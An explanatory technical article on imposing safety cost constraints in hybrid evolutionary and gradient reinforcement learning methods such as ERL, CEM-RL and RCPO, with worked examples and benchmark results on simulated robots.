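# Safety constraints in hybrid evolutionary and gradient reinforcement learning

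## Constrained reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Evolutionary search tries many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them to make the next batch. Hybrid methods, such as evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL, 2018) and CEM-RL (2019), combine the two. They maintain a population of neural networks that can control the agent, select among them by performance, and adjust some of them using a gradient, which is a computed direction of improvement.

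A safety constraint is harder to impose on a hybrid than on either approach alone, because selection and gradient steps both change the controllers, and one can undo a constraint applied only to the other. Suppose an engineer wants a walking robot to move fast without overloading its motors, but penalises high torque only in the gradient steps. Selection still ranks the population by speed, so fast walkers that overload their motors survive, and their experience fills the data from which the gradient steps learn. The method may copy the penalised controller into the population, but it ranks low there and soon disappears. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) saw torque violations rise during training on simulated robots even under heavy penalties, and attributed this to the "conflicting behaviour of EA and RL" (EA stands for evolutionary algorithm).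 Penalising torque only in selection has the same weakness in principle, because the gradient steps can still push towards speed.

The designer has to choose whether to apply the constraint in the gradient update, the selection step or both. The published evidence on that choice is limited to a few simulated studies in control, navigation and scheduling.

### States, actions, reward and cost

At each time step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, then receives a reward r and observes a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. These rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

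The environment returns a safety cost c along with the reward. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the cost of a step is the average torque on the robot's motors. Their HalfCheetah task simulates a two-legged runner whose state is described by 17 numbers and whose action consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1. The average torque over an episode may not exceed 0.4.

The standard formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected cost over an episode. The problem is then to

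maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. Feasibility concerns the true expectation, which nobody observes directly; the measured cost of an episode is only a sample of it.

A limit on expected cost also allows individual episodes to exceed it. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. For this reason, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that jointly learn reward and safety in this way as satisfying safety constraints only on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formulations, some of which require the total cost, or the cost of each step,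 to stay within its limit with probability 1. They expect policies that meet these stricter constraints to be safer but usually to earn less reward.

The average-cost version can still limit the probability of rare disasters if the designer chooses the cost well. If c is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. This is at least the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, so a limit of d = 0.05 caps that probability at 5%.

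### Critics and the Lagrange multiplier

Gradient methods need to know how a change in an action would change the return. A critic, a network that predicts future reward, supplies this. For a state s and an action a it estimates

Q_R(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards. A cost critic estimates the same sum with costs in place of rewards:

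Q_C(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Training samples past steps from a replay buffer. For a step where action a in state s incurred cost c and led to state s′, the update moves the cost critic's estimate Q_C(s, a) towards c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. Over many updates, the cost of a collision propagates back to the actions that preceded it. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a typical layout, with separate networks for the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic, each with two hidden layers of 64 units.

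With two predictions in hand, the learner needs an exchange rate between them. The Lagrangian provides one:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The policy changes so as to raise L, and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which may not fall below zero, changes so as to lower it. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, a larger λ lowers L, so the price of cost goes up. If the policy stays under the limit, a smaller λ lowers L and the price comes down. Hu and colleagues use the usual update,

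λ ← max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0),

where η is a learning rate.

Suppose the limit d is 25, the measured cost is 30, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1. The excess is 5, so λ rises by 0.5 to 1.0. An action that earns 0.8 reward at a cost of 1 was worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 before the update and is worth −0.2 after it, so training now discourages it. If the cost then drops to 12, the formula gives 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, which is raised to 0 because λ cannot be negative. Cost is then not penalized until the next violation. In practice, λ can change far more slowly. Hu and colleagues start the learner's multiplier at 0.001 with η = 0.00001. With their torque limit of 0.4, a steady excess of 0.2 would take 500 updates to double the multiplier.

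Some implementations, including that of Hu and colleagues, train a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc instead of using a separate cost critic. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of r − λc equals the value of r minus λ times the value of c, so for a fixed λ the single critic gives the same information as combining separate reward and cost critics. If λ changes, the single critic's estimates become outdated, whereas the estimates from separate critics only need to be reweighted.

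Because λ responds to past violations, cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. Much recent work tries to reduce this oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them; the classic update is a special case of this method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles constraints on individual states by fitting the multiplier with supervised regression. The choice of optimiser also affects how λ changes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Adam rescales the gradient, so the first multiplier step is the same size whether the constraint signal is large or small.

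### Populations, fitness and selection

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, describe evolutionary algorithms as evolving a population of candidate solutions through variation and selection of the fittest. In a hybrid method, the candidates are actors, neural networks that map states to actions. Each actor is represented in the search as a long list of weights. With the two layers of 256 units that Hu and colleagues use, an actor for HalfCheetah has roughly 70,000 weights.

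Each generation begins with an evaluation in which every actor controls the agent for one or more episodes. The result becomes the actor's fitness, the score by which the method ranks the population. In the simplest case, fitness is the return. Selection then determines which actors survive or reproduce. The elites, a few actors at the top of the ranking, usually pass to the next generation unchanged. Crossover combines weights from two actors into a new one, and mutation adds random changes.

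Other methods keep a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of parents. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) builds on CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a Gaussian, ranks them, shifts the centre of the Gaussian towards the best and reshapes its spread. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a simpler related method that refits the Gaussian to the elites, the top-ranked candidates.

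Ranking uses only the order of the fitness scores, so the same actors would survive if every score doubled. A constraint can therefore affect selection only by changing that order, which requires a rule for combining reward and cost into a single ranking. Suppose the cost limit is 25, actor A has a return of 100 and a cost of 30, and actor B has a return of 90 and a cost of 24. B is within the limit and scores 90. With a penalty of 1 per unit of excess cost, A scores 95 and ranks first. With a penalty of 3, A scores 85 and B ranks first. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such weights are difficult to tune and instead uses a version of stochastic ranking, which usually compares infeasible candidates by their violations but sometimes by reward alone.

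### What the critic and the ranking measure

If a simulated robot hits an obstacle once, at step 600 of a 1,000-step episode, the replay buffer stores that step with its cost. After enough updates, the cost critic predicts a higher cost for the steering actions just before the collision, and the gradient can change those actions while leaving most of the robot's gait alone. Evolutionary selection uses only the episode's total cost of 1, which doesn't show when the collision happened, and it can only keep or drop the whole actor.

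The total has the advantage of being measured by running the actor. A critic's output is a prediction, which can be badly wrong in states that the buffer hardly covers, and the gradient then updates the policy using that error. Selection based on the total avoids this problem but can be misled by small samples. For example, an actor that collides in one episode out of twenty has a 95% chance of completing a single trial without a collision.

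The two measurements may be of different quantities. At γ = 0.99, the collision at step 600 adds about 0.002 to the expected cost when discounted to the start of the episode, but adds 1 to an undiscounted total. A designer who puts a constraint into both routes must define J_C and the limit d the same way in each.

### Three meanings of "safe"

An evolutionary search samples, sorts and varies candidates. It has no goal of its own that could be judged careful or reckless, so a safety requirement has to apply to something else. Researchers have applied it in three places.

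Final-policy safety, the usual aim of Lagrangian methods, requires only that the policy be feasible at the end of training. It does not restrict behavior during training or guarantee that a given search will reach a feasible policy. Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022) found that evolution strategies lacked convergence guarantees on noisy constrained problems, and designed an algorithm to provide one in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*.

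Training-time safety requires every intermediate policy to be feasible as well. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) includes both learning and deployment in its definition of the field, but few algorithms ensure safety during learning. Of the online methods that Wachi and colleagues list for the expected-cost constraint, only one guarantees safety during training. A multiplier that rises in response to violations cannot guarantee it by itself. In a hybrid method, the requirement also covers every mutated actor, since each one is an intermediate policy.

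Execution safety is stricter than feasibility because it forbids every unsafe action, including those of candidates that selection later discards, while a cost limit above zero permits some. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) studies a closely related problem, in which evaluating a bad candidate itself causes harm, such as breaking a machine or injuring a patient. Unsafe evaluations count against a budget, and the run ends when the budget is used up. In medicine the budget is normally zero. Uchida and colleagues point out that for a robot controller it may equal the number of spare robots.

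Ordinary evolutionary search is poorly suited to this standard because mutation produces new candidates whose safety is known only after they are tested. A 2022 benchmark by Kim and colleagues tested a partial remedy called violation avoidance, which rejects a new candidate if the nearest one already tested was unsafe. On the harder of two test functions, the method found good solutions when unsafe evaluations were unlimited, but it did much worse when none were allowed, because the first unsafe evaluation came early and ended the run.

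Uchida and colleagues' 2024 method does better by drawing a safe zone around each candidate already known to be safe. If a candidate has a cost of 15, the limit is 25, and cost changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, then everything within (25 − 15)/20 = 0.5 of that candidate is safe. The method moves any sample outside all the zones to the nearest point inside one. The maximum rate of change is an estimate, so errors remain possible, but on benchmark functions the search reached the optimum with few or no unsafe evaluations. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to binary variables.

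Both versions assume that a single evaluation measures a candidate's safety value without noise. A policy's expected cost, however, is an average over random episodes, and estimating how fast it changes across some 70,000 weights is a much larger task than the benchmark problems. Most hybrid methods avoid the problem by training in a simulator, where a discarded actor does no damage. Requiring only the final policy to be safe is reasonable in a simulator, but not when the population runs on hardware.

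## How ERL and CEM-RL combine a population with a critic

ERL and CEM-RL maximise reward and have no safety constraint. ERL uses the critic's gradient to train one separate learner, which it periodically copies into the population, whereas CEM-RL applies gradient steps directly to half the population in every generation. A safety constraint added to the gradient would therefore apply to one network in ERL and to half the actors in CEM-RL.

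### ERL: a learner beside the population

Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, start with ten actors with random weights, plus a learner and its critic. The learner uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Every actor controls the robot for one to five episodes, depending on the task. Its fitness is its average return. Every step of every episode goes into a replay buffer that holds the latest million.
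2. ERL ranks the actors and keeps the top 10% to 30% as elites. It fills the other places with the winners of small random tournaments and with crossovers between elites and those winners. Each non-elite then has a 90% chance of mutation, which changes about a tenth of its weights.
3. The learner runs one episode with noise added to its actions, and these steps also go into the buffer.
4. The critic and the learner train on random batches of 128 steps from the buffer.
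5. Every one to ten generations, ERL copies the learner's weights over those of the weakest actor.

In step 4, the critic learns in the same way as the cost critic above, but from rewards. Its target for a stored step (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQ′(sᵢ₊₁, π′(sᵢ₊₁)),

where Q′ and π′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the learner, which keep the target steady. The learner's weights θ then move in the direction

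(1/T) Σᵢ ∇ₐQ(sᵢ, a) ∇_θ π(sᵢ), evaluated at a = π(sᵢ),

where T is the batch size. The first factor is the change in action that would raise the predicted return, and the second converts it into a change in weights. The target depends on the stored reward and next state but not on which actor produced them, so the learner can train on other actors' experience. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy.

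The population thus sends the learner only data, and the learner sends back only weights. The other actors never take a gradient step themselves.

Khadka and Tumer showed the benefit on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. With a reward at every step, ERL and DDPG solved the task within 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone took about 22,000. When the reward came only at the end of each episode, DDPG failed, evolution alone still took about 22,000 episodes, and ERL needed fewer than 10,000. Fitness is the total reward over an episode, so delaying the reward does not change how actors rank, and selection biases the buffer towards experience from actors that scored well. Ranking actors by a cost known only at the end of an episode should be equally easy.

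ERL beat DDPG on all six tasks tested in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five runs per task. It also beat evolution alone on every task except Swimmer, where the two were about equal. Removing selection cut performance by about 80% on the two tasks where this was tested.

Selection discarded the injected learner 2% of the time on HalfCheetah, 23% on Walker2D, and 76% on Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, the learner ranked among the elites 84% of the time. These learners optimized only reward, so a learner with a cost penalty would probably survive selection less often.

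Selection sometimes helped even on HalfCheetah. Leaning forward makes the robot faster, so the gradient pushes it to lean further until it falls over, and gradient training alone often fails to recover. Actors that fall earn low returns and drop out of the population, which helps the search avoid this failure.

### CEM-RL: gradient steps inside the population

*CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018) replaces ERL's genetic algorithm with the cross-entropy method and removes the separate learner. It stores a mean μ and a variance σ² for each weight of the actor network. A full covariance matrix would also record how the weights vary together, but it is too large to compute for networks of this size.

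In each generation, CEM-RL draws ten actors from the Gaussian and sets five aside. For each of the other five in turn, it trains a shared critic and then moves the actor along the critic's gradient. If the previous generation produced 10,000 environment steps, the critic trains on 2,000 batches per actor, and each of the five takes 10,000 gradient steps. All ten then run one episode, which supplies their fitness and new data for the buffer. The five with the highest returns, z₁ to z₅, become the elites and determine the next Gaussian:

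μ_new = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

σ²_new = Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − μ_old)² + ε.

The factors wᵢ sum to 1 and can either all equal 1/5 or favour the higher-ranked elites. The term ε is a small extra variance that shrinks over time and stops the search from narrowing too early.

Suppose a single weight has an old mean of 0.50 and all elites have equal factors. Three elites are untrained actors with values of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and two are gradient-trained actors with values of 0.60 and 0.65. The new mean is 0.55. Leaving out ε, the standard deviation is about 0.08, because the formula measures spread from the old mean. The two trained actors shift the search toward their values and widen it. If all the trained actors had ranked in the bottom half, and the five elites were untrained actors with values evenly spaced from 0.48 to 0.52, the mean would have stayed at 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

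Selection discards gradient steps that lowered fitness. Sigaud (2022), in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search*, gives this as a main reason for combining the two approaches. A gradient estimated from limited samples can be quite wrong, and a pure gradient method applies it without checking the result.

However, the check is loose. CEM-RL evaluates an actor only after its gradient steps, so it compares the actor with the rest of the population, not with the actor as it was before those steps. An actor that got worse still counts if it stays in the top half. With one episode per actor, luck can also decide the ranking.

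The check also covers only return. Suppose a gradient with a cost penalty lowers an actor's return from 100 to 90 and its cost from 30 to 20. If five other actors have returns of 95, the refit excludes the safer actor, just as it would exclude one that training had damaged. The actor's experience stays in the buffer either way.

Pourchot and Sigaud tested CEM-RL with DDPG and with TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation. The table gives mean final returns over ten runs.

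| Task | CEM alone | TD3 alone | ERL | CEM-RL with DDPG | CEM-RL with TD3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 9,630 | 8,684 | 11,035 | 10,725 |
| Hopper | 1,055 | 3,355 | 2,288 | 3,444 | 3,613 |
| Walker2D | 928 | 3,808 | 2,188 | 2,865 | 4,711 |
| Ant | 487 | 4,027 | 3,716 | 2,170 | 4,251 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 63 | 350 | 268 | 75 |

The TD3 version of CEM-RL clearly beat TD3 alone on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and beat it by less on Hopper. The two scored about the same on Ant, though TD3 alone had the higher median. ERL uses DDPG, so its fairest comparison is with the DDPG version of CEM-RL, which did better than ERL on three tasks and worse on Ant and Swimmer. It is less clear how much training ERL received, because the caption to the ERL comparison lists one million steps for every method, but the text lists two to ten million for ERL, depending on the task.

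Pourchot and Sigaud trained five actors with TD3 alone to test whether several actors sharing a critic would do as well without selection. These actors averaged 9,662 on HalfCheetah, 2,056 on Hopper and 3,934 on Walker2D, all lower than the scores of CEM-RL with TD3. Selection therefore seems to help, although CEM-RL also had twice as many actors.

The pattern reverses on Swimmer, probably because the critic's gradient there points away from good policies. This does little harm to ERL, because selection rejects the one bad learner and the rest of the population evolves as usual. CEM-RL suffers more because it trains half its population with that gradient. If all five trained actors rank at the bottom, the elites are the five untrained ones. If the elites are also weighted equally, the new mean is an average of random draws, with no selection among them. A cost penalty that reliably lowered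 the trained actors' return could have the same effect on CEM-RL if the ranking ignored cost.

CEM-RL keeps its population more varied than ERL does. In ten ERL runs on HalfCheetah, about 55% of the populations consisted of actors that shared more than 80% of their weights on average. Variety matters because selection can favour a feasible actor only if the population contains one, and near-identical actors are likely to be all feasible or all infeasible.

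### Variants

Later hybrids change what the population and the gradient learner exchange. Collaborative ERL, as Sigaud describes it, keeps ERL's design but trains several TD3 learners, each with a different discount factor, on one shared buffer. All of them enter the population, and selection keeps those that perform well. Genetic soft updates instead build a population from mutated copies of the learner. If a copy outperforms the learner, the method moves the learner's weights part of the way towards the copy's, so the population influences the learner through weights as well as data.

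Proximal distilled ERL uses the critic in crossover. Bodnar, Day and Lió (2019), in *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, found that ERL's standard operators often destroy what the parents had learned. Two networks can behave similarly but have different internal features, so exchanging rows of weights between them may produce a child that behaves like neither. In proximal distilled ERL, each actor keeps a memory of up to 8,000 recent steps, and a new child trains on a mixture of its parents' memories. In each state, the child imitates whichever parent's action the critic scores higher. The method also makes mutation gentler by dividing the random change to each weight by a measure of how strongly that weight affects the actor's actions.

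Bodnar and colleagues reported higher returns than ERL, TD3 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient method, on five locomotion tasks. Their crossover would need separate attention under a safety constraint, because with a critic that predicts only reward, it would pass on whichever parent's action had the higher predicted reward in each state, even if that action were the more dangerous one.

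Two methods from 2025 share the name *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*. In the version by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), all agents share one network, and each has its own short vector, called a gene, as an extra input. Selection, crossover and mutation act only on the genes. Every agent also takes gradient steps on its own experience, while one master agent learns from all agents' experience, with corrections for the differences between their policies. With 64 agents, the method averaged 35.8 successes per episode on a simulated task in which two robot arms reorient an object. The best baseline, a similar gradient method with six agents and no genetic algorithm, averaged 2.2. Because the agents share a network, a cost penalty in one agent's gradient would also change the others' behaviour.

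*Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen, 2025) forms its population by copying a single network that PPO has trained for 30,000 steps. Crossover between elites then produces new actors, each of which either mutates or receives 500 more steps of PPO. As in CEM-RL, the gradient acts on members of the population. On the Atari game Breakout, the method scored 3.15 ± 1.45 against PPO's 3.02 ± 1.43, with 27% fewer samples. On Pong, it scored −6.25 ± 3.42 against PPO's −8.03 ± 5.17 but used about 50% more samples. The spreads overlap in both games, so the evidence that the method produces better policies than PPO is weak.

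Sigaud describes other variants that reduce the number of evaluations by estimating some actors' fitness from the critic instead of running them, and that do so more often as the critic improves. This weakens selection's advantage over the gradient in judging cost. If a cost critic supplied both the gradient and the ranking, an error in the critic could distort both.

### When other actors' experience misleads the learner

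Off-policy training lets a critic learn from any actor's experience, but not all experience is equally useful. DDPG and TD3 normally train on data from recent, slightly noisy versions of the policy they are improving. In ERL, with ten actors and one learner running episodes of equal length, about 91% of new data comes from policies other than the learner's. Zheng and Cheng (2023) examined the consequences in *Rethinking Population-assisted Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*.

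Let ρ(s) be the frequency with which the population visits state s divided by the frequency with which the learner visits it, and let α be the population's share of the data. Their main proposition amounts to saying that the mixed data multiplies the learner's gradient at s by

1 + α(ρ(s) − 1),

compared with training on the learner's own data. At α = 0.91, a state that the population visits three times as often as the learner gets a weight of 2.82. A state that only the learner visits gets 0.09. The critic has a similar problem, since a network with limited capacity fits the commonest states in its data best.

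Zheng and Cheng did not study safety costs, but the same weights would apply to a gradient from a cost critic. If the learner alone has started to take a dangerous shortcut, few of the steps in each batch will show the danger.

Earlier comparisons could not isolate this effect because ERL and the gradient methods collected data and updated their networks on different schedules. Zheng and Cheng therefore gave each method eleven simulated robots. In ERL, ten robots ran population actors and one ran the learner, which now used TD3. In the baseline, all eleven ran copies of a TD3 learner. Both methods made one gradient update per step of a single robot, up to three million updates, with ten runs per task.

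ERL with its original genetic algorithm did worse than the baseline on both tasks tested, HalfCheetah and Ant. Many of its actors earned low returns, so poor data could have been the cause. To rule this out, Zheng and Cheng switched to an evolution strategy, which samples actors around a mean. This kept the actors' returns close to the learner's. They also measured how much the learner's actions differed from the other actors' actions in the states those actors visited.

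The difference was small on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the learner performed about as well as the policy at the population's mean. It was large on Hopper and Walker2D, where the learner performed worse than the mean policy despite training on high-return experience. On Walker2D, larger differences also coincided with worse and less stable learning.

Their remedy uses two buffers of 500,000 steps, one for the learner and one for the population. A fixed fraction m of every training batch comes from the learner's buffer. The table shows the learner's best average return over the last 100 evaluations.

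| Task | TD3 alone | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 15,157 | 13,871 | 14,691 | 14,512 | 13,922 |
| Hopper | 3,236 | 3,374 | 3,110 | 3,671 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,751 | 6,693 | 6,700 | 5,716 | 5,888 |
| Walker2D | 5,325 | 4,988 | 5,534 | 5,528 | 5,495 |

The setting m = 0.1 is close to the mix in an ordinary shared buffer. More of the learner's own data helped on Hopper and Walker2D, although m = 0.25 gave the lowest return on Hopper. On Ant, mostly population data gave the best return, and on HalfCheetah no mixture matched TD3 alone. No single fraction suited every task, and Zheng and Cheng recommend methods that adjust it automatically. The returns are not comparable with those in the CEM-RL experiments because eleven robots collected far more data per run.

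On Hopper and Walker2D, the policy at the population's mean outscored the learner at every value of m. On Walker2D with m = 0.5, it scored 6,150 against the learner's 5,528. Zheng and Cheng therefore suggest the population mean as an alternative final policy. A designer who used it in a constrained version would need to check separately whether that policy meets the safety constraint, because a penalty in the learner's gradient does not act directly on the population mean.

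CEM-RL has a related difficulty that these experiments did not test. Its critic trains for five actors one after another, and the target yᵢ uses the next action of whichever actor is currently training. As a result, the critic's estimates may not be accurate for any of the five.

### Four places for a constraint

The data in the buffer determines which dangers a cost critic can learn about, so each stored step has to include its cost. Unsafe actors are useful because they add collisions that a safer learner would rarely have. Deleting unsafe steps would leave the critic without examples of what to avoid. A designer can instead control how often each kind of experience is sampled for training, as the fraction m does for the learner's own data.

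Adding a constraint to the gradient replaces ∇ₐQ_R with ∇ₐ(Q_R − λQ_C), which moves the policy towards actions with a better balance of predicted reward and cost. In ERL this changes only the learner, as ERL with a cost penalty does. In CEM-RL it changes five of the ten actors before they are ranked.

The ranking has wider effects in ERL, where it determines the elites, influences which other actors reproduce and identifies the actor that the learner will overwrite. In CEM-RL it determines which five actors shape the next Gaussian. A ranking that includes cost applies to every actor, however it was produced, but selection is limited to actors the search has already produced.

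The fourth place for a safety constraint is the rule for injection or replacement. ERL copies the learner into the population without first checking its fitness, and overwrites the actor with the lowest return. That actor may be slow but safe. A designer could admit the learner only if its measured cost is at most d, or overwrite the actor with the largest violation instead. According to Sigaud, CSPC already applies such a test to reward, injecting a learner only when it performs substantially better than the evolved actors. With genetic soft updates, a designer could use a similar test to decide whether the learner should move towards a mutated copy.

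CEM-RL's gradient-trained actors are already in the population, so it has no separate injection step. These actors affect the next generation only if they rank high enough. Constrained CEM-RL therefore adds cost to both the gradient and the ranking.

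## Constraints in the gradient learner only

The simplest constrained hybrid keeps ERL's ranking by return and changes only the reward that the gradient learner trains on. Hu and colleagues tried this with a fixed penalty on torque and with reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which adjusts the penalty during training. Neither method gave good returns within the torque limit on all five simulated robots. The researchers blamed the population, but constrained learners that train without a population often fail too.

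### How RCPO sets the penalty

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the reward r with r − λc and let the Lagrange multiplier λ change during training. Three updates run side by side:

1. The critic learns to predict the discounted sum of r − λc.
2. The policy moves towards actions with a higher penalised value.
3. After each episode, λ changes by the usual rule, using the measured cost.

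The multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so it is nearly constant while the policy and critic adjust to it. In the robot experiments, its learning rate was 0.0000005, against 0.0003 for the policy. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy under several assumptions, including this difference in speed.

The robot tasks limited average torque over an episode. A critic cannot learn an average by working backwards one step at a time, as it does with a discounted sum, so RCPO trains the critic on discounted torque to guide the policy and updates λ from the measured average. An error in the critic can distort the policy's updates, but it does not affect the check on whether the policy meets the limit.

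Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six MuJoCo robots. All versions used PPO, which trains only on data from the current policy, and none had a population. The table gives the final average torque, which had to stay below 25%, followed by the return.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
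| Walker2D | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty of 0.1 stopped HalfCheetah from running but barely changed Humanoid's torque. Even a penalty of 100 left Humanoid above the limit. RCPO met the limit on three robots and missed it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. On Walker2D, PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's return.

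Fixed penalties transfer poorly, according to Tessler and colleagues, because robots differ in how much reward they can earn. A penalty large enough to restrain a robot that earns large rewards outweighs the rewards of one that earns little. The problem also arises within a single run, because rewards grow as the policy improves. A penalty strong enough late in training may be so strong at the start that the robot learns only to keep still.

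### One critic or two

RCPO needs only one critic, which predicts the penalised reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), constrained actor-critic methods more often train separate reward and cost critics.

The two designs differ most when λ changes. If a gait incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted future cost is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so raising λ from 1 to 2 should lower its penalised value by 50. With separate critics, the new λ multiplies a cost estimate that is already 50, so the policy's gradient reflects the full change immediately. With a single critic, the next training target falls by only 0.5, because the rest of the target is the critic's estimate for the following state, which still reflects the old λ. The critic therefore needs many updates to reflect the full change.

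A replay buffer can make this worse. If it stores the penalised reward r − λc as one number, each old step keeps the λ from when it was collected. Storing r and c separately lets the program recompute the penalised reward with the current λ whenever it samples a step. The algorithm that Hu and colleagues published for their method stores r, c and the λ at collection, and uses that old λ in the target, so its critic learns from a mixture of λ values. PPO avoids this problem because it discards old data.

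Separate critics also allow the program to treat errors in reward and cost differently, for example by deliberately overestimating cost. However, they introduce a risk if the program also uses the cost critic to update λ. The standard update in *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) averages Q_C over states from the replay buffer and compares the result with d. In ERL, most of those states would come from the population, so λ would depend partly on the learner's predicted cost in states that the learner may never visit. Updating λ from the learner's own episodes, as RCPO does, avoids this problem.

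### ERL with a penalised learner

Hu and colleagues ran ERL with eight fixed penalties, from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the last. They used Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Hopper and Swimmer, all with the torque limit of 0.4. Training lasted one million steps, with five independent runs per test.

Penalties of 0.1 or less usually gave higher returns and more torque than penalties of 1 or more. No single value suited every robot. The smallest penalties gave returns of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, whereas a penalty of 0.1 gave a return of 200 on Swimmer.

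For later comparisons, Hu and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 as the best fixed penalty. This is close to no penalty, because torque cannot exceed 1 and so the penalty removes at most one point from the return over 1,000 steps. Yet this version scored about 2,000 points more than ordinary ERL on Ant. Such a small penalty is unlikely to have caused that directly. Variation between runs or some other difference between the implementations is more plausible, so smaller gaps between the curves should be interpreted cautiously.

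RCPO-ERL, the version with RCPO, met the limit only on Ant. Ordinary ERL, which has no constraint, also met the limit on Ant, so Ant is a weak test of the method. RCPO without a population met the limit on Ant and failed on the other four robots, so adding a population did not change which robots met the limit.

The multiplier λ may have been too small in both cases. It started at 0.001. Torque could exceed the limit by at most 0.6, so at the learning rate Hu and colleagues used, each update could add at most 0.000006. One million steps of HalfCheetah make 1,000 full episodes, so if λ changed once per episode, it could not have passed 0.007. The penalty for full torque would then have been at most 0.007 per step, compared with an achievable reward of about 7.5 per step. If the code instead updated λ at every gradient step, λ could have grown to several units. The published algorithm for ECRL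 shows one update per generation, which would keep λ even smaller than updating it once per episode.

The results with large fixed penalties are harder to dismiss. With λ at 1, 10 or 100, HalfCheetah's torque fell quickly at first, then rose again along with its reward between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Walker2D and Hopper showed similar rises.

### Does the population's data favour reward?

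Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the conflict between reward-only selection and the penalised learner. They argue that once experience from actors selected for return dominates the buffer, the learner's gradient points towards reward alone.

The paper gives no population size. With ERL's usual ten actors and 1,000-step episodes, the learner would supply 1,000 of the 11,000 steps in each generation, or 9%. Hu and colleagues also copied the learner over the lowest-ranked actor in every generation. The copy runs an episode in the next generation before selection can remove it, so the learner's policy would supply 2,000 steps, or 18%. In a training batch of 512 steps, about 93 would come from the learner's policy and 419 from other actors.

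This share is the same from the second generation onwards, and new data never displaced old data because the buffer held one million steps, the full length of training. The proportions alone can't explain why torque fell first and rose later, but the actors' behaviour can change. At 100,000 steps, only about nine generations have passed and most actors are still poor runners. By 500,000 steps, selection has had about 45 generations to find fast ones, so the timing is consistent with the explanation.

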